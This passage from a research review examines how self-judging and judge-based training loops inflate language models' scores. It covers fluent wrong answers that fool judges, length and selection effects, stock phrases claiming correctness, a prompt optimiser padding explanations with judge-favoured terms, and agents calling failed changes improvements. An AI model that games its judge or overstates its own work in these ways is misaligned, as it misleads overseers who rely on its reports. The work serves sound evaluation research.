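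The ablation is weaker evidence that the rule prevents runaway growth, because the third-round model had already trained with the rule and one round without it lengthened answers by only 5%. Wu and colleagues did not publish results from a loop that ran without the rule from the start.

### Overrating without longer answers

The gap can grow while length stays steady. In the first two rounds of meta-rewarding, answers lengthened by only 3%, from 1,943 to 2,001 characters, while the judge's scores drifted sharply upward. Later loops such as *SERL* (2025) reward shorter winning answers, which holds length down and removes any warning that longer answers might have given.

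Holding length down can also make other problems worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model against a separate reward model and added a penalty for length. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (short pieces of text), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected the training pressure from length to confidence. A self-judge that favors confident answers could presumably cause the same shift.

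On mathematics problems, response length would have been a useful warning of a growing gap for a Gemma model but a misleading one for a Qwen model. When Zhou trained the Qwen model on its own verdicts, the wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average after training than before. The Gemma model's outputs lengthened in the three runs where its pass rate inflated, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. In the two runs without inflation, the share ended at 12% and 23%.

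Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models against separate, frozen judges, in 12 pairings of model and judge. In one pairing, wrong answers that fooled the judge were about as long as those that didn't, at 186 and 183 tokens. In the other 11, the fooling answers were shorter, for example 124 tokens against 146, but average length still rose during training in 10 of them. The judges in those 10 pairings caught longer wrong answers more often, so someone watching only average length might have wrongly blamed length for the judges' mistakes. In the last of the 11, average length fell from 91 to 54 tokens, and the model fooled its judge more thoroughly than in any other pairing.

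These solutions were short, limited to 256 tokens, and length may affect a judge's scores differently for essays or advice. For open-ended answers, rapid growth in length is a good reason to collect outside scores but not a substitute for them, and steady length is only weak evidence that the gap isn't growing.

### Comparing answers of similar length

A more direct test is to sort the answers into length bands and calculate the gap within each band. In the invented example below, the self-judge overrates long answers more than short ones in round 1. The last two columns show two possible results for round 3.

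| Length | Share in round 1 | Share in round 3 | Gap in round 1 | Round 3, result A | Round 3, result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 characters | 70% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 or more | 30% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| All answers | | | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

In result A, the gap grows by 0.20 overall but not within either length band. The model has moved toward the long answers that its judge already overrated, so the overall growth is real but due entirely to length. In result B, the gap grows by 0.40, and half of that growth remains within the bands, so something besides length must be inflating the scores.

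Comparing answers within a narrow length band also helps when the outside judge is biased toward long answers. If the bias depends only on length, it is about the same for round 1 and round 3 answers in that band, so it cancels when we compare the rounds. It would still distort the overall gap.

Each band needs enough answers from both rounds. Dubois and colleagues make a similar point about win rates, which become unstable when one group of answers is small. The prompts in a band can also differ between rounds, since the few short answers left in round 3 may all be replies to easy questions. To avoid this, researchers can work prompt by prompt and fit

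dᵢ = k + b · log₂( Lᵢ(3) / Lᵢ(1) ),

where dᵢ is the change in the gap on prompt i and Lᵢ(t) is the length of the answer in round t. The constant k estimates how much the gap would have grown if length had stayed the same. If almost every answer became much longer, k is again an extrapolation. Researchers can then have each version of the judge score a fixed set of answers with and without padding, which measures directly whether its taste for length has changed.

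## How far do self-judgments drift from correctness on checkable tasks?

Zhou's school-maths experiment produced the largest published gap between self-assigned scores and an answer key. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters judged 71.6% of its own answers correct before self-rewarding training and 93.8% afterwards, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Most of the final 73.5-point gap existed before any training, though. The model already overrated itself by 50.7 points, and training added about 23.

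### How the loop inflated the pass rate

Zhou's loop is similar to the original self-rewarding loop but uses pass-or-fail verdicts instead of a 5-point rubric. In each iteration, the model writes and judges four answers to each of 128 training questions, and each preference pair contains one passing answer and one failing answer. Each run had two iterations, and Zhou used three random seeds. The audit covered 1,319 separate test problems.

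The low accuracy was deliberate. The model had to give a final answer and a trace in a fixed format, with its usual reasoning switched off. It gets 93% of these problems right when it works through them. Suppressing the reasoning produced many wrong answers for the judge to accept or reject, which makes leniency easy to measure. For the same reason, the 73.5-point figure is a poor guide to what would happen in a loop where the model can reason freely.

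To find out whether the answers had changed or only the judge, Zhou froze the original judge and, on a subset of 128 problems, had it grade the wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. That increase is enough to explain the rise in the pass rate on those problems, so the growth is almost entirely unearned gain rather than judge drift. The number of wrong answers barely changed, but the later ones were more convincing. Larger models did no better. The frozen judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

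In longer runs of five iterations, the pass rate climbed to about 90% and stayed there, while accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points, which is within the noise. The gap therefore grew early and then levelled off, since a judge that already accepts nine in ten wrong answers has little room to overrate the model further.

A control experiment shows that DPO alone did not cause the inflation. Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but chose the preference pairs with the answer key instead of the model's own verdicts. The gap then moved by less than 1 point, whereas the pass rate rose by 14 points with the model's verdicts. Even with the answer key, accuracy improved by only 3 points, so the flat accuracy in the self-judging runs is weak evidence that self-judging prevented learning.

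Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google, using five seeds and 256 audit problems per run.

| Seed | Pass rate | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 41.0 → 57.9 |
| 1 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 41.4 → 62.9 |
| 2 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% | 41.0 → 36.8 |
| 3 | 65.2% → 81.6% | 24.2% → 25.4% | 41.0 → 56.2 |
| 4 | 65.2% → 64.1% | 24.2% → 24.2% | 41.0 → 39.9 |

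The three large increases are far too big to be sampling noise. But the gap grew by an average of about 10 points over the five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to 24, so five runs are too few to establish that this loop widens Gemma's gap on average. The runs seem to fall into two groups. In some, the model finds a kind of wrong answer that its judge accepts, and DPO reinforces it. In the others, this doesn't happen within two iterations.

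### Why accurate models show small gaps

The formula introduced earlier gives the gap in terms of accuracy A and the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates:

gap = (1 − A) · FPR − A · FNR.

Zhou's figures for the 4B model fit the formula well. Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones. With an accuracy of 20.9%, the formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 50.7 points, which equals the observed gap. After training, the rates were 90.6% and 3.5%, and the formula gives 71.6 points. The reported gap is higher, at 73.5 points, because it averages three seeds, while the error rates come from the seed with the least inflation.

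Zhou compares the formula's ceiling on the gap, 1 − A, with the results in four settings.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling in points | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| 4B model, step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
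| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not reported |

With step-by-step reasoning, the gap was only 8.6 to 12.5 points across Zhou's tests, mainly because the model gave few wrong answers for the judge to accept. In the third row, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, which matters more than the 8.6-point gap to someone relying on it to catch errors. If the model had been wrong as often as it was without reasoning, the same judge would have produced a gap of about 43 points.

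On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, training did not inflate the model's self-assigned scores. The model slightly underrated itself, by 4.1 points, so it must have rejected at least 4.6% of its truthful answers.

Low accuracy allows a large gap but doesn't guarantee one. Before any training, the 4B model got 63.7% of hard competition problems right, so its gap could have been as large as 36.3 points, but it was only 8.6. When Zhou trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own verdicts, the gap grew less than it had for Qwen. Llama initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, a low false-positive rate. Zhou therefore calculates a risk score by multiplying the initial false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers. This score correctly ranked the settings by how much inflation to expect.

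No judge can pass more than 100% of answers, so the ceiling in its basic form can't be falsified, although Zhou says it can. The testable version uses the accuracy measured before training, as the table does. It assumes training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged, which is true of Zhou's runs but not of some others.

### The judge could have solved the problems

The 4B model was lenient even though it could do the maths. Zhou first changed the judging prompt to tell the model to solve each problem itself and reject the candidate answer if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the model write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, and counted the candidate as correct only if the two matched. The model could see the candidate in both versions. With this second change, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, and its own answers were right 97%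 of the time.

Under the first prompt, the judge's false-positive rate was too high for it to have been recomputing the answers independently. A judge that solves each problem itself and accepts only an exact match will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate. This model solves 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. The measured rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so seeing the candidate answer must have influenced the verdict. Zhou calls this anchoring.

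The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B judged the Qwen model's answers. Its discrimination (the share of right answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted) rose from 0.08 to 0.91 when it had to commit to an answer before judging.

Zhou also trained with a stricter reward, for which the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate. The inflation disappeared, and no wrong answers in the audit received the reward. Accuracy stayed flat, as one might expect, since even using the answer key as the reward had improved it little.

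This is a strong result for problems the judge can solve, but most self-rewarding loops will benefit less. Zhou prevented the writer from reasoning but let the judge work out its own answer, so the judge was far more capable. In an ordinary loop the two have the same abilities, and if the judge solves only 20% of problems, its false-positive rate can be as high as 80%, which offers almost no protection. The judge may also repeat the writer's mistakes. On programming tasks, committing to its own solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match.

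### Separate judges are fooled too

Wang's experiments show that a separate judge model that never changes can overrate answers just as badly as a model judging itself. Self-judging may therefore not be the cause when a model overrates its answers after training on its own verdicts. The models that wrote the answers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the eight judges ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion. The writing models were trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, using a judge's calibrated confidence that the final answer was correct as the reward.

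The table shows seven of the 12 pairings. AUC is the chance that the judge initially scored a right answer above a wrong one. The other columns compare the start of training with step 150, on 200 problems outside the training set.

| Writer | Judge | Judge's AUC | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Growth of gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 69 |
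| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 56 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 42 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 11 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 39 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 23 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 12 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy, averaged over seeds, never measured more than 4 points above its starting level in any of the 12 pairings. In the first row, the writer started at 33% accuracy, which would limit the gap to 67 points if accuracy didn't fall. The gap reached 98 points because training eliminated nearly all of the writer's accuracy.

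Most of the accepted mistakes were ordinary wrong solutions written in fluent prose. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B writer worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the solution.

Wang ran the same training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B writer's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges' rewards probably kept that model from improving. The 0.5B writer gained 2.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. As in Zhou's control, the flat accuracy is partly due to a training recipe that produces little improvement.

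Accuracy can also appear to rise when the model has learned nothing. During training, models sample answers with some randomness, and the accuracy of these samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the 1.5B writer with the 3B judge, it rose by 23 points in the first 50 steps. When Wang had the model give its most likely answer instead, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the random samples more like the answer that was already most likely. Researchers who track only the accuracy of sampled answers could mistake this for improved reasoning.

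Better judges were fooled less deeply. Wang measures depth as the share of the available room that the false-positive rate uses up,

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the rate before training. A judge that starts by accepting 20% of wrong answers and ends by accepting 60% has h = 0.5. Across the 12 pairings, h late in training had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial AUC. Within each model family, the larger judge had a lower h, but size was a poor guide across families. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

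Zhou's data don't suggest that this carries over to self-judging, so stronger models may not be safer judges of themselves. Applying Wang's formula to the frozen-judge results gives h of about 0.69 for the 4B model, 0.88 for the 8B and 0.73 for the 14B, with no downward trend. In a self-judging loop, a larger judge comes with a larger writer, which may cancel the benefit of the better judge by producing more convincing mistakes. Wang's attempt to separate the judge's ability from its lead over the writer was inconclusive with 12 pairings.

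The 1.5B writer and 1.5B Qwen judge are the pairing closest to self-judging because they come from the same model line, though their later training differed. Acceptance was near 100% while accuracy fell, much as in Zhou's results. Because Wang's judges were frozen, the experiments can't show whether a judge grows more lenient when it trains along with the writer. They do show that severe inflation can occur without shared parameters or a preference for one's own work.

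### Early gains and late collapse

Self-judging can also work very well for a while. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same kind of grade-school problems, but let it reason. After each solution, the current version of the model was given the problem, the full solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability it assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the answer key.

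With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. They contained stock phrases to the effect that the answer must be correct, or repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

The ceiling on the gap helps explain the sequence. Near peak accuracy, even a very lenient judge can overstate accuracy only slightly. As accuracy falls, the gap can grow. Someone who stopped measuring at the peak would have concluded that the self-judge was reliable, although it was already too lenient.

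Very little outside information was enough to stabilise training. Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answers to a fraction of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable when the fraction was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. A writer that relies on persuasive phrases presumably loses reward on those problems, and it has no way to identify them.

Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a live self-judge and a frozen copy in shorter runs, which agrees with Zhou's finding that the answers changed more than the judge. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, report a case where the judge may have been the main problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere to follow instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. The model judged its own responses against a checklist. After 400 steps,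 its score on the rule-based test had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while its self-assigned reward had risen. With the original model as a fixed judge, the score was still 73.8% after 200 steps.

Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to a judge that increasingly approved every response. When the writer and judge share parameters, training can raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the judge more permissive, and the objective does not favour improving the responses. Their explanation is plausible, but rescoring a fixed set of old responses would have tested it directly. The risk is probably smaller in a DPO loop, where the pairs train only the writer and any change in the judge is a side effect.

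They then added judging examples with known labels, examples from the current model and a penalty for yes verdicts on failed responses. The best version reached 77.0%, compared with 85.0% with a much larger outside judge. These stabilised runs lasted only 100 steps, which is too short to rule out a later collapse.

### What could reconcile the failures with the successes?

The best evidence for self-judging comes from the Countdown and integration experiments of Simonds and colleagues, also published as *RLSR* (2025). With the most explicit of four judging prompts, self-assigned rewards improved the Countdown model's performance on an exact outside measure about as much as rewards from a checking program did.

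One likely reason is that Countdown answers are much easier to check than to find. A solver has to search through many combinations of numbers, but a judge only has to work out one expression and confirm that it uses the right numbers. *RLSR* bases its argument for self-judging on this difference. In Zhou's word problems, the final answer is a single number, and checking it properly means solving the problem again. A judge can skip that work and score the solution on whether it looks right. *S3Gym* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents in games, where a model's scores for its own actions became less reliable when success depended on hidden rules or an opponent's strategy.

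The Countdown judge also saw only the final answer, so the writer could not use its reasoning to persuade the judge. Hiding the reasoning may have helped, but it was not sufficient, since three of the four Countdown prompts still failed. It was not necessary either, since the model trained by Rentschler and Roberts improved greatly with a judge that saw everything.

Another condition is that the model must be able to raise its reward by getting more answers right. The studies by Zhou and by Rentschler and Roberts used closely related models, the same maths problems and judges that saw the full response. The most obvious difference is that Zhou switched off reasoning in the model that wrote the answers. A model that can reason its way to many more correct answers can raise its reward that way, at least until it has few mistakes left to fix. Without reasoning, it can raise its reward mainly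 by making convincing mistakes. The two studies also used different training methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The kind of error a judge makes may matter more than how often it errs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect rewards and concluded that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find and reproduce the judge's mistakes. Random errors mostly slow learning. But in one experiment they describe, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar flaw took effect only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

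For random errors there is a simple theory. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the outcome depends on the sign of

J = TPR − FPR,

where TPR is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. If J is positive the model learns, if it is zero the model drifts, and if it is negative wrong answers take over. This J is the same quantity as Zhou's discrimination. The 4B self-judge started at 0.31, which should have allowed slow learning, but training reduced it to 0.06. The theory covers errors that don't depend on how an answer is written, and Zhou's model was learning to write answers that the judge would wrongly accept. Measuring J once, before training, would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

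The self-judge may also contribute less to some reported gains than it appears to. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen maths model's score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but one possible explanation is that the model had memorised test problems. An improvement on a well-known maths test is therefore weak evidence that a reward was accurate, particularly for Qwen models. This objection applies less to Countdown puzzles, because a program can generate new ones and because the three weaker judging prompts led to poor results with the same model.

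*RLSR* suggests that judges may become harder to fool as models improve. In its experiments, small judges were easy to exploit, while GPT-4o resisted exploitation under every prompt. But GPT-4o was judging a much weaker model's output rather than its own. Larger judges also aren't always harder to fool. Gupta and Joshi collect results in which meaningless responses, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, fooled a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6%.

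To test these explanations against one another, researchers would need to use one model and one training method, and vary whether the writer's reasoning is on and whether the judge sees the full solution or only the answer. They would also need to continue training well past the point where accuracy peaks, since Rentschler and Roberts saw the collapse only after training far beyond it.

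## Does the gap grow without training?

The gap between self-assigned and outside scores can widen while the model's weights stay the same. This happens when a model picks the answer it scores highest from a larger set, or when it keeps revising an answer until it gives it a higher score. Every round of a self-rewarding loop starts by picking the answers the model scores highest, so some of the overrating in the training data comes from this selection.

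### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a self-assigned score equals an answer's true quality plus an error. Among answers to one prompt, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The errors have a mean of zero, so the model doesn't overrate its answers on average.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of k scores lies on average κ_k standard deviations above the mean, where κ_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws and 2.07 for 32. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so each accounts on average for half of the winner's lead. The winner's expected error is therefore

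κ_k / √2,

or 0.73 for the best of 4 answers and 1.46 for the best of 32. The winner is also better than the average answer by the same amount, but its score overstates that advantage by a factor of two.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a more general version of this model. If quality has variance σ_q² and the error has variance σ_e², the winner's expected error is

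κ_k · σ_e² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²).

Assuming equal variances may make the judge look more accurate than it is. Landesberg found a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. If this simple model held and the reference scores were exact, quality would explain 0.27², or about 7%, of the spread in the judge's scores, and the other 93% of a winner's lead would be error. This was partly due to coarse scoring, which gave 67% of pairs tied scores. When the judge compared two answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement instead of 21%.

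Only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt have this effect, because equal leniency toward every answer cancels out. Averaging several judgments reduces errors that vary randomly from one judgment to the next. If half of the error variance is random, averaging eleven judgments, as in meta-rewarding, lowers the expected error of the best of seven answers from 0.96 to 0.59. Most of the remaining error comes from persistent biases, such as a preference for tidy answers, which further judgments would repeat.

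### What happens as the number of candidates grows?

Xu and colleagues tested this with three open models that translated Yoruba into English. Each model wrote up to 32 translations of a sentence, scored them and picked the one it scored highest. The table shows the bias of the chosen translations on the 25-point scale described earlier, with outside scores from BLEURT. The second column gives the winner's error in the equal-variance example, to compare how the two grow.

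| Candidates | Error in the example | DeepSeek-MoE | Mixtral | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 1.46 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

The bias grew for all three models between 1 and 32 candidates, though Mixtral's fell at first. That dip may be noise, or Mixtral may have picked better translations from the small set. LLaMA2's bias more than doubled, but it had nearly stopped growing by eight candidates, probably because no candidate can score higher than one that already has a perfect score.

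The experiment mimics the selection step of self-rewarding and stops before any training. Xu and colleagues report only the bias for each number of candidates, so their results don't show whether the chosen translations were better than the average candidate.

In Zhou's programming experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself, while hidden unit tests determined which programs worked. With one candidate per problem, the model's judged pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the model chose from 16 candidates, the gap was 58.8 points (95% interval, 50.6 to 66.9), but the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

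The true pass rate probably rose so little because many problems were too hard for the model. If all 16 programs are wrong, no method of choosing can find a right one, but each program gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. A judge that independently accepts each wrong program 20% of the time will accept at least one of the 16 about 97% of the time.

A larger judge from the same family, with 8 billion parameters, still had a gap of 37.8 points on the same programs. Zhou then made it commit to its own solution before judging, which removed the gap on single programs. When it chose from 16 programs, the gap was still 22.7 points. This resembles the equal-variance example, where a judge with no average bias overrates the answers it selects.

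The size of the gap also depended heavily on the judging prompt. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B underrated the programs it chose by 10.6 points. Choosing from the same programs with a lenient prompt, it overrated its choices by 72.2 points. The 58.8-point gap therefore applies only to one model with one prompt. The gap's growth with the number of candidates is the more general result.

### Ten revisions of a translation

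A model can also search for a high score by revising one answer repeatedly. In the revision experiments by Xu and colleagues, the model wrote a translation, listed its errors, rewrote it and scored the new version. It kept the new version only if it scored higher than the old one. The self-assigned score could never fall, so a rise in that score alone is not evidence that the translation improved.

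A graduate student rated 50 Yoruba–English examples from before the first revision and after the tenth.

| Model | Human score | Self-assigned score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |

By the end, all three models gave their translations nearly perfect scores. A single rater is a weak standard, but nearly all of the growth in bias comes from the self-assigned scores. GPT-4's 6.4-point rise would be justified only if its revisions had removed more than one major error per sentence and the rater had missed the improvement. GPT-3.5's bias grew least because its self-assigned scores were close to the maximum from the start. (Gemini's average scores imply a starting bias of 8.4, slightly below the reported 9.62.)

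One example of this is a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's first translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation described "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", which repeats the same mistakes in slightly different words. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

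GPT-4 fixed the sentence when it had better feedback. Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own error reports with those of InstructScore, a separate model that could see a correct translation. GPT-4 received only the location, type and severity of each error, and two revisions raised the human score from −11 to −1. This is an ideal case because InstructScore had access to the correct translation, but the result still suggests that GPT-4 failed mainly because it judged the translation badly, since it could produce a nearly correct version once it knew where the errors were.

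Revision did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, though not more accurate, according to an automatic measure. In another task, the models had to write a text containing about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 included every word in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% of its fifth revisions. Its estimate of its own progress rose even faster, so the gap can widen while the answers improve.

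Xu and colleagues also compared LLaMA2 models of three sizes. The 70-billion-parameter model's bias levelled off after the fifth revision, while the bias of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models kept growing. They conclude that larger models are less prone to this kind of overrating. That may be right, but a model that translates better has less room to overrate itself, like the accurate models in Zhou's tests. Deciding between these explanations would require plotting the self-assigned and outside scores separately.

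### What does a shared conversation change?

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used much better human ratings to study revision. A model revised each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. The same model acted as author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge gave written feedback and a score from 1 to 10, and the author used both to write the next version.

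The researchers recruited 23 annotators with humanities backgrounds and had three of them grade each version using the judge's rubric. No annotator saw two versions of the same essay, so none could give a later version credit just for having changed.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores started close to the human scores, rose over the first revisions and then levelled off at a high value. The human scores fell in the last revision. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human scores either levelled off after one revision or declined later.

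Pan and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier conversation, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the essays had come to exploit a fixed weakness in GPT-3.5. The overrating resembles judge drift more than unearned gain. The judge's weights stayed the same, but the text it read before each verdict grew longer.

In the translation experiments by Xu and colleagues, picking and keeping whatever scored well is enough to explain the rise in the model's scores. A growing conversation can't explain it, because the model saw only the latest version or feedback.

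Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds of the conversation the author and the judge could see, giving each either one or three. The gap was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and larger at three rounds than at one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

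This explanation is less certain than the main result. The gap was not significant when the judge saw one earlier round and the author saw three, which is evidence against the alternative that a judge rewards an essay for following the judge's earlier advice. But each combination had only 23 essays, and finding a significant gap in one combination and not in another doesn't show that the two gaps differ. A direct test of that difference, with more essays, would be more convincing.

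GPT-4 overrated its revised essays less than GPT-3.5 did. Its scores were higher than the human scores in the middle revisions, but the human scores rose toward the end. GPT-4's revisions seem to have improved the essays, at least on this task.

A more recent experiment found no harm from a smaller amount of shared text. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested whether judges accept more faulty code when they also see the coding agent's description of its work. On patches that failed their tests, the description changed the acceptance rate by −1.5 points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol, all within the margin of error. However, the judges saw only a single final message and had not spent several rounds advising the agent. The result is good evidence that a self-report alone need not mislead a judge, but we can infer little from it about long shared conversations.

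### Do newer models still do this?

Both revision studies used models from around 2023, and no one seems to have repeated either study on current models with human raters. Newer work covers parts of the question.

Current models can overrate finished work. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents predict their scores on hidden tests, and both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated by about 20 points on average. On one project, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the work had gone badly but still predicted scores of around 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini put its chance of success at 77% on tasks where it succeeded 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work usually made their estimates more accurate.

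Not every model overrates itself on every task. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own assessments of merchants' risk with ratings from human experts. On average, GPT-5.1's ratings of itself matched the experts' almost exactly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 rated themselves about one point higher than the experts did. All these figures measure the gap at one moment, so they can't show whether it grows with repeated revision.

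Hu and Tang followed a recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, as it rewrote its own instructions for sorting questions and bank queries into categories over 20 generations. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. The loop scored each version against an answer key, so neither leniency nor self-favouring could affect the scores.

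When the loops started from instructions that already worked well and used 16 test items, their reported gains averaged 12.5 points on questions and 14.1 on bank queries. On 600 other items, accuracy had changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 test items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8. Each average comes from only four runs, but the large overstatement with 16 items held up when Hu and Tang added four more. Selection can therefore make a 2026 model appear to improve when it hasn't, even if every individual answer is scored correctly.

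Results are similar for agents with vaguer goals. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had a frontier agent make repeated changes and measured the effect of each on simulated users. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes had no effect or made things worse. When the agent's own verdict decided which changes to keep, the loop accepted all of them and lost 19% of the best result it had reached. With a judge that read the full text and the history of its own verdicts, 44% of the accepted cycles were still setbacks. The same judge made no false acceptances on a task where success was visible in the work itself. This was a small pilot, but its results fit the contrast between Countdown puzzles and word problems in the training experiments.

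The largest recent divergence comes from a company's prompt-optimisation system. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running agents that rewrite prompts for contract and compliance review. In one case, a rewritten prompt raised the judge's pass rate for the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The new prompt included instructions to fill the explanations with terms the judge scored favourably.

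The writers and judges all came from one model family, though they were separate calls with separate instructions. The test sets were small, mostly under 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. A rise of 57 points is still hard to attribute to chance, particularly since Wahi could read the new prompt and see how it worked.

Wahi also reports a more encouraging run on 100 cases, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 on 19 held-out cases. This is reasonable evidence that the prompt was not overfitted to particular cases. But a language model judged both sets, so a prompt tuned to that judge's preferences would also have done well on both. Held-out cases protect against lucky selection, as in Hu and Tang's loops, but do much less to protect against a judge's consistent preferences.

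### What selection passes on to training

In the equal-variance example with four answers per prompt, the judge overrates the winner of each preference pair by 0.73 on average and underrates the loser by 0.73. The judge's scores for the two differ by 2.9 points on average, and half of that is error. So the training pairs contain a gap that the model's answers as a whole didn't have, even before DPO changes any weights.

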